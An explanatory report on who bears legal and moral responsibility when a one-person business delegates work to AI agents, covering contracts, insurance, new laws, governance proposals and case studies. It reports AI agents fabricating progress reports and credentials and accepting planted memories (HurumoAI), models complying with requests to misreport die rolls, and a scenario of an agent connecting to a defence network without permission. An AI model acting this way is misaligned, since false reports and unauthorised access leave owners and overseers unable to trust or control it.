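If the agent misread the page, the owner will usually find it hard to make the agent's supplier pay for the glasses under a standard business contract for AI software. In these contracts, the supplier typically promises no particular level of accuracy, tells the customer to check the output and excludes lost profits. The supplier also often caps its liability at the fees the customer has paid over a period such as the previous year. For an agent that costs €60 a month, a one-year cap would be €720, which is more than the €380 order. But the owner would first have to show that the supplier broke the contract, and one wrong order may not be a breach if the supplier never promised accuracy.

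Some contracts also include an indemnity, which requires the business using the software to reimburse the supplier if an outsider sues over how the business used it. A shop could then face both its own customer's claim and the supplier's legal bill. Owners should look for this clause before they compare prices. A sole owner rarely has the bargaining power to remove it, but can choose another product or avoid using the agent for risky tasks.

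These terms bind only the shop and the supplier. Outsiders may still be able to sue the supplier directly. Diez's *From Hire to Fire* describes *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a man applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's systems and was rejected every time. A US court let him pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, which supplied the screening tools but wasn't the employer. Businesses that use such tools can be liable too. A tutoring company, iTutorGroup, paid $365,000 to settle a US regulator's claim that its software automatically rejected older applicants.

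Developers also face legal action over safety. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The case concerns cyberattacks and has not yet established any liability. If the state won, a shopkeeper would still not get back money spent on unwanted glasses.

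Insurance may cover some of the losses the contracts leave with the owner, but rarely under one policy. General liability insurance usually covers injuries to other people and damage to their property, so it might pay if a glass burnt a customer, but it wouldn't normally pay for surplus stock. Professional indemnity insurance covers some losses from careless advice. Cyber or crime insurance may pay if a fraudster tricks the agent into sending money, though some insurers require a person to confirm new bank details by phone.

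General insurance policies were written with human mistakes in mind, and insurers have begun to limit their exposure to AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for claims arising from generative AI. An owner should therefore tell the insurer what the agents do and ask in writing whether the policy covers actions that no person approved.

*Law at the Speed of AI* raises the question of strict liability, which would make deployers pay for harm an agent caused even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. It warns that this could discourage people from using agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. However, strict liability would spare injured people from having to prove what went wrong inside unfamiliar software. For a sole owner, much would depend on whether affordable insurance was available before strict liability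 took effect.

### Newer laws

Legislators have added rules on product safety, defences in court and human supervision. Some have not yet taken effect.

| Law | Applies from | Main effect on a very small shop |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | 1 January 2026 | It can't defend itself by arguing that the agent caused harm autonomously |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | It is liable for defective goods it imports into the EU |
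| California's SB 947 | 1 July 2027 | None until it has employees |
| EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products | None for refunds, stock orders, adverts or bookkeeping |

Suppose the kitchenware shop puts the surplus glasses on sale. A customer asks whether they can hold boiling tea. The manufacturer says in its instructions that the glasses are for cold drinks only, but the agent drafts a reply saying yes. The owner approves it along with thirty other requests. A glass then cracks, and the tea scalds the customer's hand.

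The customer could claim against the shop for its careless answer, or because the glasses didn't match the shop's description. If the shop is a limited company, its owner might also face a personal claim for carelessly approving the reply. The wholesaler has a good defence if it passed on the right instructions.

The **Product Liability Directive** makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, even if nobody proves the manufacturer was careless. The glass may not be defective if its label warned against hot drinks, but the manufacturer would have a weaker defence if its own instructions were wrong. The directive also treats software, including AI, as a product. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after it is sold. It is unclear whether one wrong answer about a glass would make the customer agent defective.

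The shop is usually a retailer under the directive. It becomes liable if an injured person can't find a responsible company in the EU and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. If the shop imports the glasses from outside the EU, it can be liable for a defect just as the manufacturer is. The rule that the purchasing agent may never add a supplier therefore protects the shop from more than fraud, since one cheap supplier outside the EU could make the shop liable as an importer. The shop can't use the directive to recover the €380, because it covers compensation to people for injury and damage to private property or data, not to businesses for bad purchases.

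If the customer sued in California, the shop couldn't argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46) bars that defence for any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. The shop could still argue that its reply didn't cause the injury, that the injury was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly to blame. The customer would still have to prove the rest of the claim.

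The bill's sponsor presented it as a guardrail that would last as the technology develops (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The ban stops everyone in the supply chain from blaming the software, but doesn't settle how the developer, the seller of the agent and the shop should divide the damages.

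The **EU AI Act** regulates how businesses use AI before anything goes wrong. The uses it classes as high-risk include selecting job applicants, deciding whom to promote or dismiss, and assessing whether a person is creditworthy. None of the kitchenware shop's agents does these things, but one would if the owner used it to shortlist applicants for a first job in the shop.

Under the Act, a business that deploys a high-risk system must follow the system's instructions, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. The business must also assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The developer must design the system so that these people can understand its limits, override it and stay aware of automation bias. In a one-person company, the owner has the authority but may not have the training. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that a supervisor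 must catch, and the programmers who fixed only 39% of hidden defects would probably have seemed competent from their qualifications.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to the dates in the table. Small firms must also meet the supervision duties, but they face smaller fines. The maximum fine for breaching a deployer's duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A shop that sells €300,000 of goods a year could therefore be fined at most €9,000. A separate rule already requires developers to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, unless it is obvious.

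The text of **SB 947**, California's "No Robo Bosses Act", forbids employers to rely solely on an automated decision system when disciplining or dismissing employees (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). An employer that relies on one "primarily" must have a person corroborate the decision, for example from personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the person can't corroborate the output or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must give the employee a written notice that explains what happened and whom to contact, and the employee can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

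Each violation carries a $500 civil penalty, and in some court actions the employer may also have to pay damages and legal fees. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The law has no exemption for small employers, so it would cover a shop with one employee.

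The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the Act doesn't define "primarily relies". If the Act had been in force at Andon Market, where people at the lab supplied facts that changed the agent Luna's recommendation, both sides could have argued over whether the decision primarily relied on Luna. A reviewer who only rereads the agent's summary probably hasn't corroborated much. Checking the timesheets and speaking to the employee would be safer and produce a better decision.

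In 2025, California's governor vetoed a broader bill that, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. The new law, SB 947, leaves out contractors, on whom one-person companies often depend. If a designer loses a client because an agent scored her work badly, SB 947 does not entitle her to notice, although discrimination law and her contract may still protect her.

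### Proposals for new legal structures

The existing approach assumes that a court can find the person or company behind an agent. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think this will get harder. In their opening scenario, set in 2030, someone lets an AI app improve a slow home internet connection. The app starts 17 copies of itself and consults agents that run on other companies' models. One of them connects the house to a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody recognises the one that approved the connection.

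Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and defend itself in court. Any action on its behalf would need a secure digital certificate, which the owner would give to a manager agent. That agent could pass limited permissions to others. Anyone harmed could use the certificate to trace an action to the A-corp and its human owners, who might be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

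Arbel and colleagues also intend the proposal to influence the agents directly. An A-corp that had to pay damages would have less money for the computing power its agents need to pursue their goals. They expect this to encourage agents to choose trustworthy subordinates and obey the law, while badly run A-corps would run out of money. They say this would work whether or not AI systems are conscious.

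Arbel and colleagues consider the objections that their proposal treats software too much like a person, that agents might behave well only until they could safely turn on people, and that A-corps might give AI systems too much power. A more immediate problem is that A-corps may not give agents an incentive to be careful. If the purchasing agent's A-corp paid for 288 unwanted glasses, the owner would still bear the loss, and the agent would probably order just as carelessly the next day.

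An owner could also put a risky agent in an A-corp that holds only €500, leaving injured people with little to claim. Ordinary companies create the same problem, and compulsory insurance could reduce it. Company law would also have to change, since Delaware, where many American companies are registered, requires directors to be natural persons. A shop with four known agents would gain little from easier tracing, though its suppliers could check that an order came from the shop.

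*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes keeping agents as legal objects and attaching better records to them. Under its Autonomy Under Law Architecture, an independent registry would link each agent to a responsible person or company. The responsible person could withdraw the agent's authority at any time. The agent would also carry "smart legal instruments", which are permissions and contracts that a program can check before each action. These could include the laws that apply at that moment.

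If the shop's purchasing agent tried to place a €1,100 order, the wholesaler's system could look up the agent's authority, find the €400 limit and refuse. This would solve the problem of limits that outsiders can't see. But the check would let the order for 288 glasses through, because €380 is within the limit and the owner approved it.

The paper acknowledges several gaps, including agents outside the system, the difficulty of drafting the instruments and the lack of real-world tests. Drafting could be the hardest part, because a program can easily check a spending limit, but "reasonable care" depends on circumstances that nobody listed in advance. The paper argues that large organisations will need something like this architecture to use agents responsibly. A small shop can get much of the benefit by setting a spending limit in its ordering account, without waiting for governments to build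 a registry.

Some legal scholars have considered **firms with no human manager**. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines a newsletter whose software collects articles, emails subscribers and takes their payments indefinitely. Owners hire managers because they can't write rules for every surprise. Fagan argues that owners have less need of managers where software can work out the right decision. He accepts that no corporation has yet eliminated managers' discretion, because nobody can fully predict how circumstances will change.

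Fagan mainly worries about software whose owner nobody can trace. The newsletter could keep earning money, and the tax authorities would have nobody to bill. Untaxed software could then undercut businesses that pay tax. If software can still be traced to its creator, he would generally make that person the owner. Otherwise, he would let the first person to take control of it keep it, and have the government reward them if the software wasn't worth having. This might bring abandoned software back under someone's control, but an injured customer would still have to find money to collect as compensation. People might also refuse to take on software that came with unpaid claims.

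The law professor Shawn Bayern suggested an even more radical arrangement in 2014, the "zero-member LLC". A founder would create an American limited liability company, write an agreement that put software in charge, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no members. Many states dissolve a company that stays without members for long, so it is doubtful whether such a company could last. Claimants could pursue only the company's assets, with no owner to add money when those ran out. The kitchenware shop's owner could not easily use this arrangement to avoid liability, because anyone who remained in charge or kept taking the profits would still look very much like an owner to a court.

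## Is it fair to hold the one person responsible?

If an agent harms a customer, the law often makes the owner or the owner's company pay. Whether the owner also deserves blame is a moral question. An owner who never saw the agent's message, and could not have guessed what it would write, may feel that they are not at fault.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual gives the operator this control by describing what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles do not normally explode.

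Machines that learn while they work don't fit this scheme. Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and makes an executive wait on the 34th floor for half an hour and miss a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Better engineering wouldn't prevent such mistakes, because the lift learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over some machines' actions to be responsible for them, and calls this the responsibility gap. Society would have to either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with the gap.

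The kitchenware shop's agents mostly don't learn in this way, because a language model usually stays the same between updates. But they are still hard to predict, because customers can write anything, the same message can get two different replies, and no manual lists everything an agent might do. Matthias also pointed out that software agents act out of their makers' sight, so a fault may go unnoticed for a long time. An owner who reads ten refund conversations a week may miss faults for the same reason.

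### What the owner did control

The usual response to Matthias is to look at the owner's earlier decisions. Although the agent wrote the reply telling a cooking school that the shop's pans would work on induction hobs, the owner had chosen to let it answer such questions and decided whether it needed approval. Matthias thought society couldn't do without learning machines for jobs such as exploring planets and controlling traffic. A kitchenware shop can answer its own emails, even if that is slower and less profitable, so the owner had a freer choice than Matthias's examples suggest.

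The owner might answer that they knew the agent would make mistakes, but not which ones. Matthias has some sympathy with this, saying that knowing 97% of lifts perform well neither rules out errors nor settles who is responsible for one. But an owner who expects one answer in twenty to be wrong, and still lets the agent answer safety questions alone, has knowingly accepted some wrong safety answers and deserves some blame. An owner who tested the agent and kept safety questions for themselves deserves much less if the agent gets round the restriction in a way nobody expected.

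Another argument for holding the owner responsible is that the owner takes the profit. It would be unfair to keep the money an agent earns and leave customers to bear the cost of its mistakes. This is a good argument for paying compensation but a poor one for blame, since people can owe compensation for accidents they tried hard to prevent. It would also, oddly, excuse the owner when the shop is losing money, because there is no profit to take. The owner's choice to delegate is a better basis for responsibility, because it doesn't depend on how well the business does.

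### Do people behave less honestly when they delegate?

So far the owner has meant no harm, but delegating can also let people benefit from dishonesty without having to ask for it directly. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with a game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants watched ten die rolls in private and reported the results. They earned one US cent for each point they reported, so reporting ten sixes would earn 60 cents, compared with about 35 for honest reports.

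Some of the 597 participants in the first study reported the results themselves. The others had a machine report them, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed the machine.

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Rules | Told the machine what to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
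| Training examples | Chose a set of example reports that were honest, sometimes too high or always six | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were much the same. Köbis and colleagues think that vague methods make cheating easier because people never have to state it explicitly. They had not expected honesty to fall from 95% to 75% when people wrote explicit rules.

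The 15% figure needs care because only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest. Someone who picked a setting at random would have been counted as honest one time in seven, or about 14% of the time. However, the main findings held when the researchers used the average number reported instead of the share of people counted as honest.

Most owners instruct agents in ordinary language, and the researchers tested this kind of instruction separately. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, according to the 390 people who wrote them. That is close to the rate for explicit rules. The researchers found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people to.

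About half of the human agents refused to cheat fully when asked, although they earned more by following instructions, but Köbis and colleagues found that GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests and Llama 3.3 with 79%. An explicit ban on misreporting at the end of each request reduced the AI models' compliance most, but usually didn't stop it. All four models are old by late 2026, so current agents may refuse more often. The results for rules, examples and goals are less likely to be out of date, because they measure what people asked for.

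Delegation can make people behave better as well as worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports an improvement in a game where a group has to cooperate to avoid a shared loss. It also describes an experiment in which people who delegated a decision about giving money away tended to pick human agents who would give the least, so the temptation to delegate selfish choices predates AI.

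In the shop, an owner who tells the customer agent to "keep refunds below 2% of sales" has done something similar to turning the dial towards profit. The agent may start questioning honest complaints, although the owner never asked it to, and the shop has no employees who might have objected. The owner can't fairly claim a lack of control, because they chose the target and could have foreseen the pressure it created. A rule such as "refund anything that arrives broken" gives the agent less room to cheat and makes it harder for the owner to deny responsibility.

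### Moral crumple zones

People can also blame an operator too much. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility for an action can fall on a person who had limited control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. A column in the British newspaper The Observer applies the idea to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Air France pilots and the safety driver in a self-driving Uber car.

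Koch and Wellbrock similarly warn small and medium-sized firms against using employees as "liability buffers" for badly designed systems. They say that anyone who reviews an agent's work needs time, criteria, evidence, training and the authority to reject or correct it. Without these, the reviewer is formally responsible but has little power. Their paper has no field data on how often this happens, but owners can use the list to check their own arrangements.

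Suppose the shop's owner pays a contractor to approve 60 of the customer agent's replies in an hour. The contractor can't see customers' earlier orders or change the agent's instructions. If someone is injured because of a reply, the log will list the contractor as the person who approved it. But the owner deserves most of the blame for designing a check that was likely to fail.

Unlike the contractor or the Uber driver, the owner chose the system, can switch it off and keeps its earnings, so they can't be a crumple zone for their own company. They can be one for a supplier that sells an unreliable agent and answers every complaint by saying the customer should have checked the output. That answer is weak when even skilled people miss many of an agent's mistakes, and weaker still if the supplier's approval screen hides the information the owner needs to check the work.

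### Tracking and tracing

Knowing what real control would require helps in judging how much blame an owner deserves. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control". *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies these conditions to AI agents.

The first condition, **tracking**, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons did. The owner can test this by giving the purchasing agent the same sales figures twice, once with a note saying the café that bought forty mugs last March has closed. If the agent proposes the same order both times, it isn't tracking the owner's reason for buying fewer mugs.

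An agent may respond well to immediate reasons and still miss broader ones. Baum and colleagues cite a self-driving car that brakes and merges correctly but ignores its driver's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. In the shop, the purchasing agent might choose the cheapest of the six approved suppliers for every order. The owner approves the choices one at a time, and each looks sensible. After three months, a local potter who has supplied the shop for ten years has received no orders, an outcome the owner would never have wanted.

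Tracking the owner's wishes isn't always enough, either. Baum and colleagues follow another philosopher, Veluwenkamp, who argues that a system should respond to the reasons that ought to guide people as well as those that do. If an owner wanted to hide a safety warning from customers, an agent that obeyed would be tracking the wrong reason.

The second condition, **tracing**, requires at least one person who helps design or operate the system to understand what it can do and to be in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it. The shop meets this condition for small refunds because the owner knows the limits set in the payment account, and therefore the worst that can happen. It may not meet it for demand forecasts if the owner can't tell a good forecast from a bad one. The model's developer knows more about the model but nothing about the shop, so perhaps nobody understands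 that part of the system well enough. Setting a spending limit would then be fairer and safer than asking the owner to vouch for each forecast.

### Anticipatory oversight

Baum and colleagues argue that the owner should exercise much of this control before the agent starts work. Approving every action defeats the purpose of having an agent, and reviewing overall results afterwards may be too late. In their approach, called anticipatory oversight, the owner writes an agenda that sets out the purposes of the work, the boundaries the agent must respect, when it should ask a person, and what it should consider in cases the rules don't settle.

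The purchasing agent's original brief left out considerations such as the owner's loyalty to the potter, so the agent could drop the potter without breaking a rule. The principal can find such omissions by looking for patterns in the agent's work, and then revise the agenda. Baum and colleagues give the example of a research leader whose agent has a good reason for declining each meeting but turns away mostly students. From this pattern, she discovers a commitment to her students that she had never written down. In the shop, a monthly list of orders by supplier would have shown that the agent had dropped the potter.

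For this to work, the software has to handle reasons that have exceptions, keep records that a person can read, and apply changes reliably. Baum and colleagues think that today's agents don't fully meet these requirements, and that organisations should postpone high-risk uses until the agents do. The shop's agents do lower-risk work, but the owner has good reason to be just as cautious about product safety.

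Baum and colleagues also offer a better reply to Matthias than the argument about profit. Matthias mentions two meanings of responsibility, being able to explain one's conduct and being a fair target for reactions such as resentment, but he makes both depend on control. Their reply separates the two meanings. Under their "strict moral answerability", the principal owes an explanation for any harm their role required them to guard against, even if they did nothing wrong. The principal is then to blame only if they can neither justify what happened nor offer a good excuse.

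Suppose the owner had told the customer agent to rely on the manufacturer's data sheet, which wrongly listed the pan as suitable for induction hobs. The owner would still owe the cooking school an explanation, but would have a good excuse. That excuse would fail if the owner had never checked whether the agent read data sheets.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can't be answerable for harm they had no opportunity to foresee. Maximilian Kiener, who co-wrote the paper, replies that even if the owner had no chance to stop a particular message, they had an earlier chance to take precautions against messages of that kind. This is convincing for a shop owner who has time to set an agent's limits, but would be less so if a supplier changed the model overnight without telling anyone.

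Anticipatory oversight takes time, and Baum and colleagues warn that a principal without support will fail at it even if the software is sound. Many sole owners lack that support. A tidy agenda and regular inspection records can also make an owner seem to have control they don't have. The paper is philosophical, so it provides no evidence on how well owners would carry out this oversight.

A one-person company does suit their account in another way, because they wrote it for a single principal. They say that software could accommodate several principals, but that responsibility would be harder to work out because it would be spread across several relationships and the agents' dealings with each other. The agenda's authority also comes from one person's roles and commitments. If the shop had two partners, one might want to keep the potter while the other wanted the lowest prices. The agent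 might then follow a compromise that neither fully supported, and each partner could blame the other for it, which a sole owner can't do. But the account doesn't cover agents that negotiate jointly, so it wouldn't apply if the shop's purchasing agent began bargaining with a wholesaler's agent.

### Many hands outside the company

Philosophers use the term "the problem of many hands" for cases where so many people contribute to a harm that nobody seems responsible. In a large firm, one employee may choose an agent, another may write its instructions, and a third may approve its work. In the kitchenware shop, the owner does all three, so it is clear who made those decisions.

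People outside the company still make decisions that affect what its agents do. They include the model's developer, the seller of the agent and the platforms that handle payments and adverts. A large firm relies on similar suppliers but may have staff who can test their products. A sole owner usually has to trust them, so a larger share of the important decisions is made outside the company. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case in which an agent is built on open-source code from contributors around the world, and finding one responsible party may be practically impossible. They compare the agent to a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden. A court can seize the ship itself, and they suggest that courts could similarly seize an agent's funds. This would add little in the shop's case, because its agents have no money of their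 own.

Baum and colleagues' classification of failures is more useful to a shop. Suppose the customer agent tells someone that a glass dish is safe over a gas flame when it should have passed the question to the owner.

| What went wrong | Type of failure | Who has to answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner never told the agent to pass on safety questions | Specification | Owner |
| The seller's software lost the instruction when it shortened a long conversation | Translation | Provider |
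| The model received the instruction and ignored it | Compliance | Provider |
| The agent had made the same mistake last month, but the owner didn't read the log | Inspection | Owner, or the provider if the log was unreadable |

Several of these failures can happen together. Baum and colleagues say that one party's responsibility doesn't shrink when another party is responsible too. The owner and the provider can each owe the customer a full explanation, though they may have to divide the compensation. In the two cases that the table assigns to the provider, the owner is still answerable for the precautions they took.

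In practice the customer will ask the owner first, and may never learn the provider's name. That is reasonable as long as the owner can get answers from the provider. Baum and colleagues hold that the customer is still entitled to an answer even if the owner can't reconstruct what the agent did. The owner can prepare by choosing a provider that keeps readable logs and gives notice before it changes the model. If no provider offers either, the owner still has to answer the customer, but has a better excuse for an incomplete answer.

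## What have one-person companies shown so far?

Some real companies, unlike the invented kitchenware shop, now serve thousands of customers with only one or two people on the payroll. Reporters often measure them against a prediction by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. According to Buntz's *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* (2026), Altman predicted in 2024 that a single entrepreneur using AI would create a business worth more than a billion dollars. Marketplace's *What happens when all your coworkers are AI?* (2025) describes the same idea as one person running the company with an army of AI agents. OpenAI sells the models such a founder would need, so Altman has an interest in people believing him.

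Neither of two well-known candidates has clearly passed Altman's test. Investors valued Polsia, which has one employee, at $250 million. The $1.8 billion often cited for Medvi, which has two employees, is a sales forecast rather than a valuation. A company's valuation is the price investors would pay for it, which can be far above or below its yearly sales.

### Are there more solo businesses?

Stripe, which handles payments for online businesses, has counted thousands of solo operators on its platform with more than $1 million in revenue. Their number doubled between 2023 and 2025, and the number with more than $10 million nearly tripled, according to *The Rise of Million-Dollar Companies With Just One Employee*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. Stripe's chief economist, Ernie Tedeschi, thinks AI now gives people without contacts or business experience a "built-in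 business partner".

He may be right, but the count would also rise if successful solo businesses moved to Stripe from a competitor. It measures revenue, so a trader who buys goods for $1 million and resells them for $1.1 million counts the same as a programmer with almost no costs. A solo operator may also pay several contractors. The article doesn't compare operators who use AI with those who don't, which would better test Tedeschi's explanation.

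The US Census Bureau counts applications to start a business. Taylor Bowley, an economist at the Bank of America Institute, found that applications in the information sector, which includes software, had risen by nearly 45% in a year, more than in any other industry. The share of applicants who planned to hire workers also fell more in that sector than in any other. Across the economy, applications from businesses likely to hire were flat, while other applications generally rose.

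Economists quoted in the article call this a strong sign that solo businesses are increasing, but the Census data don't track solo businesses. Two friends can start a company with no plans to hire. Many applicants never open a business, and others may decide to hire once they have customers.

A study of 50,000 startups, co-written by Rembrand Koning of Harvard Business School, found that those focused on AI tended to have 25% fewer employees. At that rate, a startup that would otherwise have eight employees would have six, which is still far more than one. A startup that sells AI products doesn't necessarily use AI to run itself. AI startups may also differ from others in age, funding or type of customer, so the gap alone doesn't show that software replaced staff.

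Koning also believes that a weak job market has pushed some people into starting businesses. Samir Ahmad, who left the telecoms company Verizon to work for himself, mentioned burnout after the pandemic as well as AI. All of these causes could be contributing. To separate them, researchers would need to compare similar founders who began using AI at different times or never used it.

### HurumoAI

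The journalist Evan Ratliff tested Altman's idea by founding a company, HurumoAI, in the summer of 2025 for his podcast *Shell Game*. He gave AI agents names and jobs, including chief executive, chief technology officer and head of human resources. Each had its own memory and could use email, chat and the phone.

Ratliff had hoped the agents would set up the company by themselves, perhaps within a week. In Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), he explains that they did nothing until an email, a message or a calendar alert prompted them. Once they started talking, they couldn't stop, because each reply prompted another. One agent would describe a weekend hike it had supposedly taken, another would reply that it loved that trail, and the conversation could go on until the company ran out of credits on the platform that ran the agents. Ratliff later told them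 to reply only once or twice in certain conversations.

The agents also reported progress that hadn't happened. One might phone Ratliff to say the company had tested its product with 200 users when it had run no test. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, he said that about 10% of what they reported was made up, and that he had to work out which 10%. If each of the kitchenware shop's four agents sent one report an evening and one in ten was false, the owner would receive at least one false report on about one evening in three.

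Some false claims became permanent. When Ratliff asked the chief executive, an agent called Kyle Law, about his background, Kyle claimed to have studied at Stanford and worked at two startups. The system recorded this in Kyle's memory, a document that eventually ran to about 300 pages, and Kyle repeated it whenever anyone asked. Strangers could add to the memory too. If someone wrote to Kyle about a trip they had supposedly taken together, Kyle would reply warmly and the system would record the trip. A fraudster could use the same trick on a shop's purchasing agent to get recorded as a past supplier.

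The agents were good at some of the work. Ratliff could ask Kyle to find investors interested in AI and email each of them, and Kyle would finish in about 15 minutes. Some of the email addresses were wrong, and some investors asked where Kyle had got theirs. The agents also wrote all the code for an app, Sloth Surf, which watches videos for people who are about to procrastinate and emails them a summary. Ratliff said that thousands of people had used it, but the company had raised no money.

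The agents were much worse at deciding what was worth doing. When outsiders suggested new features, the agents tended to start building them without considering whether the features were a good idea. Ratliff found that getting agents to do this kind of work took him longer than doing it himself. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the agents could carry out decisions but were poor at ratifying them. They were no better at monitoring. When an agent supervised a human intern, it could forget what it had asked her to do, so it couldn't check whether she had done it.

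HurumoAI is useful evidence partly because Ratliff had little reason to hide its failures. Failures such as a lying chief executive also made his podcast more entertaining, so he had a reason to welcome them. He had told the agents to act as startup staff, and he warns that outsiders who can't see an agent's instructions can't tell how much of its behaviour was a performance. He built the system in mid-2025 and expected it to be obsolete soon, so newer agents may make things up less often.

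### Polsia

Ben Broca, whom some reports call Ben Cera, launched Polsia in December 2025. The company sells an AI "co-founder" to people who want their own business. The user supplies an idea, and the software builds a product, fixes bugs, answers customers and runs adverts. It works every night, then emails the user a summary of its work and its plan for the next day.

Broca uses agents to run Polsia as well. They answer his email, help write code, sign up subscribers and grant refunds. By the time of the Wall Street Journal article, Polsia had 10,000 paying customers and Broca had raised $30 million, but he was still the only employee. Chowdhry reports in *Polsia* that the company was then worth $250 million, a figure taken from Broca's own LinkedIn post. Investors therefore own part of the company, about 12% if the valuation included the new money.

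Polsia is the clearest real example of an owner letting agents issue refunds, the kitchenware shop's most common decision. But the article doesn't give a refund limit or an error rate, so a shopkeeper can't tell from it how much freedom it is safe to give agents.

According to GTMnow, Broca steps in only for relationships and for decisions that need a lot of background knowledge. He also gives customers his phone number and tells them to text him when they have a problem. If one customer in a hundred texted in a given week, he would get 100 texts, or five hours' work at three minutes each. If a fault affected everyone and one in ten texted, he would have 50 hours' work to do alone.

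Broca can't check what the software does for each customer. Reading one night's 10,000 email reports would take him almost 28 hours, at ten seconds each. The customers have to do the checking, and he told Garfinkle (2026), in *The one-person unicorn*, that he wants to reach the "99%" who are not technical. Such a customer may be able to judge an advert for dog grooming well but not know whether the website keeps its customers' addresses safe. Customers also learn about much of the work only after the software has done it, which is level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Work that the software announces in advance, with time for the customer to stop it, is level 6.

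### Medvi

Medvi sells weight-loss and erectile dysfunction drugs online. Many are compounded drugs, which pharmacies mix themselves and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not approve. The company has two full-time employees, Matthew Gallagher and his brother Elliot. News Anyway's *MEDVi's Billion-Dollar Lie* (2026), a hostile article, puts Medvi's 2025 revenue at about $401 million and its profit at about $65 million, but gives no source for the figures. Buntz reports that the New York Times saw Medvi's accounts to verify its revenue and profit.

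In April 2026 the Times presented Medvi as an example of what Altman had predicted, with projected sales of $1.8 billion for the year. To meet that forecast, Medvi would have to sell about four and a half times as much as in 2025. Some later articles, such as Pharma Now's *Medvi's GLP-1 Model Exposes Compounding Enforcement Gaps* (2026), incorrectly give the $1.8 billion as the company's value.

Gallagher said he had used ChatGPT, Claude and several other AI tools to build Medvi. Two outside firms, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, handled the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and compliance. According to Medvi's website, OpenLoop's clinicians decide whether to prescribe. So AI helped Gallagher with the work Medvi did itself, but other companies supplied the medical service customers were paying for.

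On 20 February 2026, six weeks before the Times article, the FDA sent Medvi a warning letter. The agency had found that Medvi's website falsely suggested the company compounded the drugs itself. It also objected to claims such as "Same active ingredient as Wegovy® and Ozempic®", which it said falsely implied that the FDA had approved or evaluated Medvi's versions. The agency warned that it could seize products or seek a court order if Medvi didn't correct the violations. No court had ruled on the FDA's conclusions when the letter went out.

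Medvi replied in April that it had never received a letter and that the website belonged to an affiliate, an outside marketer paid to bring in customers. Buntz points out that the FDA had addressed the letter to Medvi by name, at a Delaware address, and cited claims made under Medvi's brand. Even if an affiliate ran the site, it was selling Medvi's products, and customers had no obvious way to tell the affiliate from Medvi.

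On 3 April Buntz found more than 5,000 active Facebook and Instagram adverts for Medvi, many of them apparently from doctors who don't exist. One "Dr. Robert Whitworth" gave a Montana address that doesn't seem to exist either. Gallagher told Business Insider that affiliates placed "maybe 30%" of the company's advertising. He said Medvi's policy was to disclose AI portrayals of doctors or not use them, and that it worked to take down adverts that broke the policy. After Business Insider asked about the adverts, their number fell to roughly 2,800. On 10 April Medvi removed two real doctors from its website after Buntz asked the doctors for comment.

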